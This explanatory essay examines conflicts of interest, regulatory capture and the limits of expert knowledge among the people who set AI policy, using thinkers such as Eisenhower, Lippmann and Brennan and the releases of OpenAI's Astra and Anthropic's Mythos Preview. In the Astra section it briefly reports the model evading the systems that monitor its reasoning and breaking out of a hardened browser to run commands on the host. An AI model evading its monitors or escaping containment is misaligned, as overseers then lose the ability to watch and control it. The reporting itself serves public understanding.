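# Conflicts of interest and limits of knowledge among technical elites in setting AI policy

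## Who sets AI policy and why their judgement is questioned

AI policy consists of the laws, standards, government programmes and company rules that govern how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. It is shaped by a fairly small technical elite, meaning people whose training, post or access gives them unusual influence over it. They include executives and scientists at AI companies, political advisers, civil servants who test AI systems, consultants, think tank researchers and members of international expert panels. Some critics think these people know less about the future of AI than they suppose. Others point out that many of them stand to gain or lose from the policies they recommend. Some would leave experts only part of the decision, even if every expert were able and honest, because the public has to live with the result.

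### The people who shape AI policy

Executives and scientists at AI companies contribute first-hand knowledge of the newest systems and make some of the most important decisions themselves, such as when to release a model. Von Knebel writes in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, that nearly all the expertise needed to govern the most advanced AI is found in the companies that governments would have to regulate, and that regulators struggle to hire specialists because companies pay more.

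Political advisers contribute a sense of what the leader wants and the authority to get it done. Their influence can come from their post alone. For eight months Susie Wiles, then White House chief of staff, coordinated the US departments and agencies involved in AI policy, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*.

Civil servants at testing institutes contribute measurements that do not come from the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, studied more than 30 advanced systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its US counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which began as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2026. CAISSI is an independent division of the Commerce Department, though according to PBS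 News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

Consultancies provide staff and analysis, for a fee, to departments that lack their own. Think tanks, which usually depend on donors, write detailed proposals that legislators and officials seldom have time to draft. International panels produce a common statement of what the research supports, which a government can use without relying on experts from a single company or country. Some panels also write guidance, such as the ethics guidelines produced by the European Union's 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI.

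People move between these groups. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, reported that Krishnan, who shaped the Trump administration's AI action plan, was leaving the White House to start an outside institution for AI policy. Democratic officials make such moves too, and Beaty (2026), in *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*, keeps a running record of them for a campaign group, the Revolving Door Project. Governments also arrange such moves to gain knowledge they lack. A Canadian programme aims to bring 50 outside leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields into the country's public service.

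### Eisenhower's warning

People were uneasy about experts in this position long before today's AI industry existed. People mostly remember US president Dwight Eisenhower's televised farewell address of 17 January 1961 for its warning about the "military-industrial complex", the joint influence of the armed forces and the arms makers. Eisenhower also said that task forces in laboratories had overshadowed the solitary inventor, that research had become expensive, and that a growing share of it took place for the federal government or at its direction.

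Eisenhower warned of two opposite dangers. Government money could come to dominate the nation's scholars, or "public policy could itself become the captive of a scientific-technological elite". Critics of experts still quote that second warning, which appears in the transcript in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address*. Eisenhower begins the same sentence by saying that "we should" hold scientific research and discovery in respect. He wanted elected leaders to balance scientists against other forces within a democratic system, and did not object to leaders listening to them. The address also calls for "an alert and knowledgeable citizenry", though Eisenhower was talking about the arms industry there, not scientists.

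The scientists Eisenhower had in mind depended on government money. In AI, private companies hold most of the money and knowledge, so an adviser's outside ties are more likely to be to a firm with a stake in the advice. Two terms help describe this situation, but both are easy to misuse.

### Conflict of interest and regulatory capture

In 2009 the Institute of Medicine, a US body that advised on health, developed a definition of conflict of interest for doctors and researchers with ties to drug companies. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* gives it as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the professional's role exists to serve. For a doctor this includes the patient's welfare; for someone who advises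 a government on AI, it would be sound advice in the public's interest. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends or colleagues. Most are legitimate within limits, but they become a problem when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision.

Conflict-of-interest rules mostly deal with money because it is easier to count, so rules can treat it more fairly. The Institute of Medicine did not think money corrupts more than ambition or friendship does.

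By definition, a conflict exists whether or not it has swayed anyone. An adviser who owns shares in an AI company and advises on rules for that company has a conflict even if all the advice is excellent. According to the National Academies text, reporting the conflict is a judgement about the situation, not about the person in it. People who hear the term as an accusation often answer that they would never let money affect their work. That may be true, but outsiders have no reliable way to check. Asking outsiders to judge the advice on its merits does not help much either, because many of the people affected by a decision lack the knowledge to do so, and those who have it may find the error only after the damage is done.

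A conflict of interest also differs from a conflict between two duties. A government tester who has promised a company secrecy and then finds a flaw the public ought to hear about faces a hard choice, but both duties have a fair claim to come first and neither involves private gain.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define regulatory capture as a process in which an industry's deliberate actions consistently or repeatedly turn regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's own. Capture is an effect on policy, unlike a conflict of interest, which is a situation facing someone who has to make a judgement.

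Carpenter and Moss, a political scientist and a historian of economic policy, think people diagnose regulatory capture far too readily. To show it, they say, a critic has to offer an account of the public interest that others could prove wrong, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interests, and show that the industry sought this shift and plausibly caused much of it. An industry benefiting from a rule proves little, because the benefit can also come from coincidence, a mistake, or a rule that serves the public and happens to suit the companies too. Their example of thin evidence is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president to leave the new railroad commission in place because it would come round to the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but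 it shows only that one observer with a stake in the outcome expected capture.

Carpenter and Moss call regulatory capture weak when industry influence makes regulation worse but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping the rule or replacing the agency. A finding of capture is therefore not by itself a reason to deregulate. In AI, capture may be most likely to happen through information, since regulators often have to rely on what companies choose to tell them.

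### Three questions inside "AI risk"

People who argue about who should judge AI risk often mean different kinds of judgement. Judging AI risk includes predicting what AI systems will be able to do, estimating how likely and how bad the resulting harms are, and deciding how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had to do all three in the late summer of 2026, when it had to decide whether to release Astra, a model good enough at finding security flaws to give an attacker real help.

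Even with full access to its own model, OpenAI needed more than three weeks to go from suspecting that Astra had reached the company's highest level of cyber capability to being sure. That level is called "Critical" in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. A model belongs there if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By 1 September, the company was sure that it had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of turning known flaws into attacks. Because the model might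 have met those flaws in training, the company built a new test from 20 recent ones, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws during that test. Experts also watched it break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the computer underneath.

The likelihood and severity of the harms are harder to establish because they depend on attackers, defenders and safeguards as well as on the model. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but it does not establish how many people will try, how many of the remaining attempts the company's other filters will stop, or what the successful ones will do.

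Britain's testers had met the same difficulty in April with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. In the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute thought this 32-step task would take a human 20 hours. But the network had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say for sure whether it would succeed against well-defended systems. The institute later reported that a newer version of the model had completed both of its simulated networks, which was better evidence of capability but still did not show how likely a real attack was. Severity again has to be estimated separately from probability. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic estimated that, for most of the organisations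 it was working with, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Someone then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released the model on 3 September, but no test can settle what counts as sufficient. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the systems that monitor its reasoning when testers pushed it to. The company still judged the release acceptable, with extra monitoring and tighter limits on the most advanced cyber work. OpenAI wrote the framework, interpreted the test results and sells the product, which is a conflict of interest under the Institute of Medicine's definition, whatever the motives of the people involved. The company had also delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its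 protections, presumably at some commercial cost, so its commercial interest did not override every other concern.

In the spring, by contrast, Anthropic had decided against making Mythos Preview generally available because of the model's large increase in capabilities, according to its technical report. It instead gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, to the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the purpose was to give defenders a head start. Within weeks, the British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it about level with Mythos Preview in its ability to carry out cyberattacks, as reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. But Willison (2026) pointed out in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities*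 that anyone could already use GPT-5.5.

The two companies thus made opposite decisions about models of similar measured ability. They may have differed in their tolerance for risk, their confidence in their safeguards, or their commercial plans. The institute's measurements cannot show which, because they cover only capability. Each company decided for itself how much risk was acceptable.

### Four positions

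Views on who should answer these questions fall roughly into four camps.

- Those who would trust qualified insiders argue that only people close to the technology understand it well enough, and can act fast enough, to manage its dangers.
- Sceptics about expert knowledge reply that skill in building AI systems does not bring an ability to foresee what those systems will do in the world, and that experts with the same training and data tend to make the same mistakes.
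- Critics of industry influence may grant the knowledge, but they object that too many of the people who have it also have money, careers or loyalties tied up in the companies at issue.
- Advocates of public decision hold that experts can estimate a risk but have no special authority to say how much of it other people should bear, since that is partly a judgement about values.

A person can hold more than one of these views. Someone might trust OpenAI's engineers on what Astra can do, doubt the company's estimate of the harm because it sells the model, and want a legislature to set the limit.

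## The case for leaving AI risk to qualified insiders

People often leave difficult decisions to specialists. A patient lets the surgeon decide where to cut, and few patients think this takes away a right. Those who would leave AI risk to qualified insiders think it calls for the same arrangement, because outsiders know so little about AI and a mistake could do so much harm.

### Lippmann's insiders and outsiders

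Walter Lippmann, an American journalist, made the classic argument for this division of labour in the 1920s. Democratic theory expects citizens to follow public affairs and hold a worthwhile opinion on every question before the community. In *The Phantom Public*, Lippmann (1925) admitted that he failed at this, though he spent most of his time watching public business, and that he had never met a president or professor who came close. He argued that education would not close the gap, since new problems appear faster than teachers can grasp them. More voting would not help either. The number of eligible American voters had trebled since 1896, yet turnout in presidential elections had fallen from about 81 per cent to 52 per cent by 1920.

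Lippmann thought insiders can decide because they are in a position to understand the problem and act on it, not because they are better or cleverer than other people. He also thought their competence was limited to their job, and wrote that excellent car makers and scientists "often talk such nonsense about politics". On this view, an AI researcher deserves trust about AI systems, but not automatically about laws.

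In *Public Opinion* (1922), Lippmann also wanted experts to prepare the facts before a decision and then leave the decision to others. His example was the State Department's Far Eastern division, which should tell the secretary of state what groups in China and Japan think and are likely to do, without promoting its own policy. He warned that an expert who takes sides soon loses influence and "begins to see what he wishes to see". A government testing institute fits this arrangement fairly well, but an AI company that builds a model, measures its dangers and decides whether to release it does not. Anyone who cites Lippmann in favour of company control therefore needs a further argument for combining those jobs.

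Lippmann still gives the public the job of judging how insiders behave. In a confusing dispute, outsiders can ask which side is least willing to submit its whole claim to an inquiry and accept the result. They can also ask whether a proposed rule includes a way to settle what it means, a way to amend it by consent, and due notice of amendments. A voter does not have to understand how OpenAI's Astra broke out of a hardened browser to see whether the company lets outsiders check its findings, or whether it can rewrite its safety rules without notice.

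### Brennan's right to competent decisions

Lippmann thought voters were badly placed to decide. The political philosopher Jason Brennan goes further and thinks many of them have no right to decide. His book *Against Democracy* (2016) argues for "epistocracy", or rule by the knowledgeable.

Brennan had earlier based the argument on an analogy with juries. If jurors convict a defendant after ignoring the trial, or because of a conspiracy theory, or because the defendant is a Muslim, nobody should have to accept the verdict, even if it happens to be correct. From this, Brennan's *The Right to a Competent Electorate* derives a "competence principle". It is unjust to use force to take away people's life, liberty or property, or to change their prospects significantly, based on a decision by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body. The same holds if a generally competent body makes the decision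 incompetently or unreasonably. Governments make such decisions and citizens cannot opt out of them, so Brennan concludes that voters should have to be competent too.

Brennan's *Return of the Philosopher King?*, a draft excerpt from the book, describes five possible systems. A state could limit the vote to competent citizens, give better-informed citizens extra votes, or weight votes by scores on a political quiz. It could also pick potential voters by lottery and require them to prepare, or let a body with restricted membership veto laws passed by a democratic body. The veto body is the closest of these to a board of AI experts. But Brennan does not want a few wise people to run the state. He agrees with the philosopher David Estlund that knowing more does not entitle anyone to rule, and relies on the weaker claim that incompetence can justify denying someone power.

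Brennan's argument gives AI insiders only limited support. The competence principle could disqualify an ignorant legislature, but it does not give a company the legislature's authority. Brennan was writing mainly about the coercive power of states, though one of his reasons, that it is unjust to expose people to undue risk, would also apply to companies. The principle applies to each decision separately. A defendant does not have to accept a careless verdict just because the jury decided all its other cases well, and by the same reasoning an AI company could not defend a careless release by pointing to its good record. Brennan also concedes that the evidence does not yet show epistocracy to be better than democracy, because nobody has tried its most promising forms.

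### Access, secrecy and speed

The insiders' advantage is unusually large in AI. In May 2023 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, argued that nobody outside the industry knew enough to say what limits on AI would be reasonable. He expected early government rules to be too restrictive and wanted the main companies to agree among themselves not to race to the bottom (Hetzner, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation...*). Schmidt had also chaired a US government commission on AI and national security, so he had experience outside the industry.

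Much of that advantage comes from access, since a developer sees a new model first and largely controls what others learn about it. But governments can get access too, and the people who test models at Britain's AI Security Institute now know a good deal that most of the industry's critics do not. Schmidt's argument is therefore strongest where no such institute exists.

Some of the evidence is also dangerous to publish. If OpenAI had fully described the unknown security flaws that Astra used in its tests while they were still unfixed, it would have helped attackers. Lippmann accepted this kind of secrecy from a leader he trusted. He didn't think it was misleading for officials to refuse openly to disclose something, and objected only when they pretended to be telling everything. By that standard, an AI company could withhold the details of an attack as long as it admitted doing so. The danger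 of publishing justifies keeping those details from the public, but government testers or a committee with security clearance could still examine the same evidence in private.

Insiders can also act faster. Lippmann doubted that any amount of publicity could give outsiders the technical knowledge they would need to act during a crisis. OpenAI released Astra two days after it became sure of the model's "Critical" rating, and no legislature could have held a useful hearing in that time. But the company could have waited. The argument from speed is strongest for emergencies, such as shutting off a model that someone is using in an attack. It is weaker for releases, where a delay usually does less harm. Legislators can in any case set limits beforehand and leave insiders to apply them.

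### The argument for hope

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group worried about AI that surpasses human intelligence. He asked that year whether the world's elites could handle the arrival of human-level AI without special efforts from groups like his. He used "elites" to mean powerful decision-makers in general, who would have to find the right experts and listen to them. His "argument for hope" runs roughly as follows.

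1. Human-level AI will probably give visible signs before it arrives. New ideas tend to need years of small improvements, performance in areas such as vision, speech and games has mostly risen smoothly, and researchers could track how well AI systems improve themselves.
2. If leaders see such signs, they will probably take safety measures. They have taken effective measures against asteroids and spend heavily on climate change, and self-interest gives them a stronger reason to act on AI than on the climate.
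3. If leaders take safety measures, things will go well. They can find the best expert opinion by simple signs such as Nobel prizes. Early AI systems can help make later ones safe, the easiest systems to build may be ones whose tendency to act is easy to adjust, and arms races can be overcome.

Muehlhauser credited the argument's structure to the researcher Carl Shulman, who did not necessarily endorse the details. Muehlhauser did not endorse the argument himself. He replied that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, that the chance of no visible signs was more than 10 per cent, and that the safety measures would probably be insufficient. The argument also needs all three steps to hold, and if each had an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all three holding would be only about 51 per cent.

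MIRI then asked Jonah Sinick to look at how policymakers had handled earlier dangers, and published the early results in *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad abilities at about the human level.) Sinick thought the 2008 financial crisis gave a small but real reason to worry. It hurt many powerful people, yet they had failed to foresee it and work together to prevent it, and senior officials had ignored a regulator, Brooksley Born, who warned about excessive borrowing. The response to chlorofluorocarbons, which damaged the ozone layer, was more hopeful, because policymakers may have acted surprisingly fast. Sinick had studied only a few cases, some briefly, and MIRI drew no confident conclusion.

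### How the premises have fared

The premise about visible signs has held up well so far. Britain's tests of Claude Mythos Preview produced one such sign, and OpenAI announced another almost four weeks before it released Astra. But a sudden jump could still come, and skilled people can take weeks to interpret the signs.

Leaders have responded to signs of AI risk, but inconsistently. Britain held an AI safety summit in 2023 and commissioned an international scientific report, and the Biden administration ordered developers to report safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But at the 2025 Paris summit, US vice president J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes this change. Companies also took measures, but competition weakened their effect.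 Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, but this gave defenders only a few weeks' head start before OpenAI released GPT-5.5. That gives little reason to think arms races are easy to overcome.

Looking for experts among prizewinners has worked better than it might sound. Yoshua Bengio, who led the international report, had won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. A leader looking for a Nobel laureate would find Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that he "couldn't see a path that guaranteed safety", as Fortune (2024) recalled. But Hinton won the Nobel a year after that warning, so a leader who waited for the prize would have listened to him a year late. The prize also rewards past discoveries, which don't guarantee good judgement about policy.

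It is too early to say whether the safety measures, including the extra monitoring OpenAI added for Astra, are sufficient. Muehlhauser's worry about inadequate measures could still prove correct.

### A scientific consensus on AI policy

Leaders who find the right experts still need a way to tell what those experts agree on. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to provide one. Bommasani says researchers must produce evidence, someone must pull it together, and the field must then work out what it agrees on. Research is plentiful, with more than 25,000 submissions to NeurIPS in 2025, and the 96 experts behind the international report pulled much of it together. But Bommasani found no established process for reaching a consensus. The proposal predates the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, whose function Bommasani considered unclear.

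Disagreement among researchers already causes trouble for lawmakers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them with state-of-the-art methods, but researchers have not agreed on which methods those are. Laws also decide which models to cover by the computing power used to train them, and researchers disagree about whether that is a good guide to risk. Bommasani thinks a consensus could establish which tests are reliable and what they cost. It would not settle what costs to impose on companies or whether to regulate at all.

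Experts agree on general safety practices more than their public arguments suggest. In the survey behind *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023), 98 per cent of respondents agreed that AGI labs should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits, restrict how people use their models, and have testers attack them. Experts from the labs agreed with the proposed practices slightly more on average than those from universities or civil society, though the difference was not significant for any single practice. This counts against the suspicion that insiders oppose safety measures in principle. But it is harder for experts to agree on which test results should stop a release.

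Bommasani's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reports on climate science. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses authors for their expertise and to balance regions, genders and disciplines. The authors work towards agreement through discussion instead of voting. Where they cannot agree, they express the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods, and dissenting comments stay on record. Governments edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science. To test the idea with few resources, Bommasani suggests a year-round working group, a special track for papers, and a conference debate with surveys before and after.

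Many researchers would say the field is too divided for this. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first, and that people who disagree about the risks can still agree on better ways to measure them. A more serious difficulty is that the IPCC's search for consensus may have led it to play down extreme outcomes. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so the process could be least useful on the questions where leaders most need help. NeurIPS also depends heavily on AI companies for money, and people from industry are prominent among its leaders and attendees. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review.

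### What the case for insiders has to establish

Before insiders can settle questions of AI risk, outsiders need to know who the real experts are. Prizes, jobs and publications identify people who are good at building or studying AI, but those people may still be poor judges of how criminals or armies will use it.

The case for leaving AI risk to experts also requires that they know the answer. They know far more than anyone else about how a model behaves in tests, but it is less certain that they know what it will do in the world. The obvious way to check is to look at their past forecasts.

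Leaving AI risk to qualified insiders requires them to report what they know honestly, even when it would delay their employer's product or embarrass the government they advise. Lippmann's test offers a partial check, since a company that refuses an outside inquiry gives people a reason to doubt it. If every company accepts an inquiry, the test provides no way to distinguish between them. Lippmann also warned that sincerity is no sign of intelligence, so a company could admit inspectors, believe everything it told them, and still be wrong about the risk.

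## The case that expert knowledge does not reach far enough

An expert can be honest, hold the right degree and work at the right company, and still not know the answer to a question about AI risk. Sceptics about expert knowledge think this happens often, because AI risk spans several fields and some of it involves unprecedented events.

### What a credential certifies

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject, far more than most people have, and the skill to reach true answers to new questions about it. Someone who knows all the evidence and leading opinions but draws mostly wrong conclusions is an expert only in a weaker sense, and a novice will struggle to tell the two kinds of expert apart.

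Credentials help less than they seem to. Established members of a field award them to trainees who have mastered the methods and facts those members consider basic. A credential therefore shows agreement with other experts, and it is worth only as much as the field's own knowledge. A doctorate in machine learning, for example, does not require knowing how criminals choose their targets.

Besides credentials, a novice can look at the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, signs of bias, and past records. The arguments are hard to judge because they rest on claims that only experts can check. A novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, which Goldman counts as a modest sign of greater knowledge. Quick, smooth answers are a less reliable sign, since they may only show practice at debating. A novice can often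 detect possible bias by finding out who pays an expert. A bias shared by a whole field worries Goldman more, because it is harder to see and also affects the other experts the novice might ask.

A track record may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see whether the prediction was right. Someone who keeps making correct predictions of this kind has shown expertise to people who have none. Some claims about AI can be checked in the same way, such as a forecast of what the next model will score on a test, but a prediction that AI will cause human extinction cannot, because nobody would be alive to confirm it.

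### Experts outside their own field

Linus Pauling won Nobel prizes for chemistry and for peace activism, then announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested the idea and found that it did not work, and Pauling accused them of fraud. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) uses the case to introduce "trespassers", people who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not. Ballantyne thinks ordinary researchers also trespass all the time without noticing, because many questions, which he calls "hybridized questions", need evidence or skills from more than one field.

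Many questions about AI risk span several fields. One example is whether Anthropic made anyone safer by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public and giving it to defenders first. That depended partly on machine learning, since the head start would last only until a competitor trained an equally capable model. It depended on computer security, because defenders had to find and repair flaws before attackers could use them. It also depended on economics, since a hospital that learns of a flaw may have no money or staff to fix it, and a criminal gang compares the cost of an attack with the likely ransom. Finally, it depended on politics, because a government that learned of the flaws could warn its allies or keep quiet and let its own spies use them. A first-rate machine learning researcher could be a novice in security, economics and politics.

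Such a researcher would need some knowledge of the other fields to defend a confident answer by arguing that those fields have nothing useful to add. Another defense, that the machine learning evidence settles the matter alone, is hard to believe while informed people still disagree.

The psychology experiments Ballantyne cites give only limited support to the defence that a clever person's skills carry over to other fields. In a 1941 experiment, boys shot BB guns at an underwater target, and those who had first learned how water bends light needed fewer shots to hit it when its depth changed. Their skill transferred, but shooting at the new depth was almost the same task. In another experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve the same puzzle when it was about warfare. People also apply skills where they don't belong. When researchers told schoolchildren that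 a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters gave a number.

Ballantyne thinks experts can address questions outside their field if they learn the second field, work with people who know it, or make conditional claims. A machine learning researcher could say what an attacker could do with a model if defenders took a month to fix a flaw, and leave security specialists to estimate how long the fix will take. This is a good rule for expert advice on AI, though it makes the advice less quotable.

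The rule also requires someone to decide where one field ends and another begins. Noah Smith, an economics writer, raises this objection in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*. It matters for AI risk because the subject belongs to no established discipline. If AI developers claimed all of it, they could dismiss an economist's criticism as trespassing. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers recognise, if trespassers also know how and to whom they should defer. By deference they mean taking the other field's opinions and debates very seriously, but not necessarily following them. That standard would apply equally to an AI scientist who advises on law and to a lawyer who thinks AI is mostly hype.

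### Numbers for existential risk

On some questions, bringing in the right fields may not be enough, because nobody has the evidence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue this about the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they examine the ways a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic and find that none works.

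An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of a crash from the records of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Human extinction caused by AI has no good reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither reveals much about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Experts can sometimes use a reliable theory to estimate a risk that has no past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike big enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often large ones occur. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by comparing computers with the brain, but their assumptions are much less well supported than those about asteroids, and the comparison does not address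 loss of control.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts, spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a chart of the results. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

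Exaggerating very small risks barely worsens a forecaster's score, so track records, which normally show whom to trust, are little help in detecting it. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, while the second never gives a figure below 1 per cent. If they answer different sets of questions covering the whole range of probabilities, reliably showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

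If both forecasters answered the same questions, the first rule would need only about 100,000 forecasts, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with less than a 1 per cent chance. Someone could run that test, but it would have to use other rare events, and a forecaster who is good at judging floods or coups may have no special insight into AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor object when a government uses risk forecasts to justify burdensome restrictions, such as stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, because it owes the people burdened a reason they could reasonably accept. They do not object to forecasting as research. They prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

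### The decision remains

A government that refuses to estimate the risk of a catastrophe still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose a restriction would certainly prevent the catastrophe, which would do 1,000 times as much harm as the restriction. The restriction is then worth imposing if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1 per cent. In deciding whether to impose it, the government acts as if the chance were either above or below that threshold.

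Rough numbers can be good enough for this decision. Both medians in the 2022 tournament were above the 0.1 per cent threshold, so the eightfold gap between them would not change the outcome. If the catastrophe were only 100 times as bad as the restriction, the threshold would rise to 1 per cent and the medians would fall on opposite sides of it. The minister would then know that the disagreement matters. Real restrictions prevent only part of a risk and can create others, which makes the calculation harder, but the minister still has to choose.

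A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a related point. Narayanan and Kapoor call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they know this if nobody can estimate that risk. The reader also asked whether policies that work when the risk is negligible should have to work when it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by saying that people who want to limit others' freedom carry the burden of proof. But that is a view about fairness, and someone who puts more weight on preventing disasters could place the burden on the companies.

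The essay gives good reason not to treat 3 per cent as a measurement, but no reason to think the true figure is low.

### Knowledge that institutions do not use

Sometimes the knowledge exists and the people in charge don't act on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, wrote the book *Inadequate Equilibria* about this. In its first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), he says he does not expect to beat the stock market, because anyone who spots a wrong price can profit by trading on it, which corrects the price. But he thought the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, and he trusted the economics bloggers who said so over the bank's own experts. The bank's governors would earn no bonus for getting it right, and nobody outside could profit by correcting them, so a mistake could last for years.

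The book gives three main reasons institutions fail in this way. Decision-makers may gain little from deciding well. People who know better may be unable to prove it to them. Or everyone may be stuck in an arrangement that no one can improve alone, as when buyers and sellers stay on a poor website because the other group is there.

Yudkowsky's main example is a formula that hospitals fed into the veins of babies who could not digest food. Its fat came from soybean oil, and many of the babies developed liver damage. In a trial with babies who already had such damage, 37 per cent of those on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 9 per cent of those on fish oil. Yet in 2012 only one American hospital could provide the fish oil formula. Researchers had little to gain from running a large study to confirm someone else's discovery, and a doctor who raised the alarm had to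 compete with everyone else who wanted the public's attention.

AI safety was another case. Yudkowsky recalls that before 2015 researchers worked hard to make AI more capable and put almost no effort into making sure it would pursue safe goals. Someone who trusted academia completely might have concluded that there was no useful safety work to do. He thinks the neglect had more to do with incentives.

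Two economists disagreed about whether incentives would also defeat efforts to manage AI in Muehlhauser's *Elites and AI* (2013), which collected opinions on how the world's elites would cope with the technology. James Miller feared a race. Two countries might both prefer to develop AI slowly, but each would be tempted to speed up, either to win or to avoid losing to a rival that had done so. Miller thought companies had a perverse incentive too. An investor who expects a failed AI project to end the world can ignore that outcome when deciding whether to invest, because money would be worthless anyway. Robin Hanson replied that Miller's assumptions were extreme and unlikely, but did not explain why.

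Others thought self-interest would help. Anna Salamon of MIRI pointed out that nobody profits if AI kills everyone, which gives people a reason to work together. The researcher Paul Christiano expected that economic pressure would keep AI under control, since a badly controlled system is less useful. He also expected each problem to be only slightly harder than the one before. The cryptographer Wei Dai granted that progress might be steady but still expected leaders to rush to respond only at the last minute, when it would be too late.

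Muehlhauser warned that the quotations did not represent any particular group and were not strong evidence of what would happen, but they do show where the disagreement lies. Christiano is hopeful on the assumption that small failures will come before large ones and give companies time to learn. Miller's fear depends on each side believing that the winner will take everything.

### The flattered outsider

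An argument that official experts can be badly wrong appeals to anyone who disagrees with them. In *Book Review* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander described *Inadequate Equilibria* as partly "a self-conscious defense of the author's own arrogance". Poor incentives may explain how a central bank could make a mistake, but they do not show that it has made one or which of its many critics is right, since a critic with an unsound theory of money could cite the same incentives.

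The evidence for the Japanese example turned out to be weak. Yudkowsky wrote that Japan's output had been falling, and that it grew by 2.3 per cent immediately after the bank started creating much more money in 2013. In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023), Matthew Barnett checked the official figures and found that, apart from the 2008 recession, output had not been falling. It grew by about 2 per cent in 2013, with no clear change in the trend. Barnett did not conclude that the new policy was wrong, and it may well have helped. But Yudkowsky had presented the episode as a rare chance to check an outsider's judgement against events, and the official figures do not show the turnaround he described.

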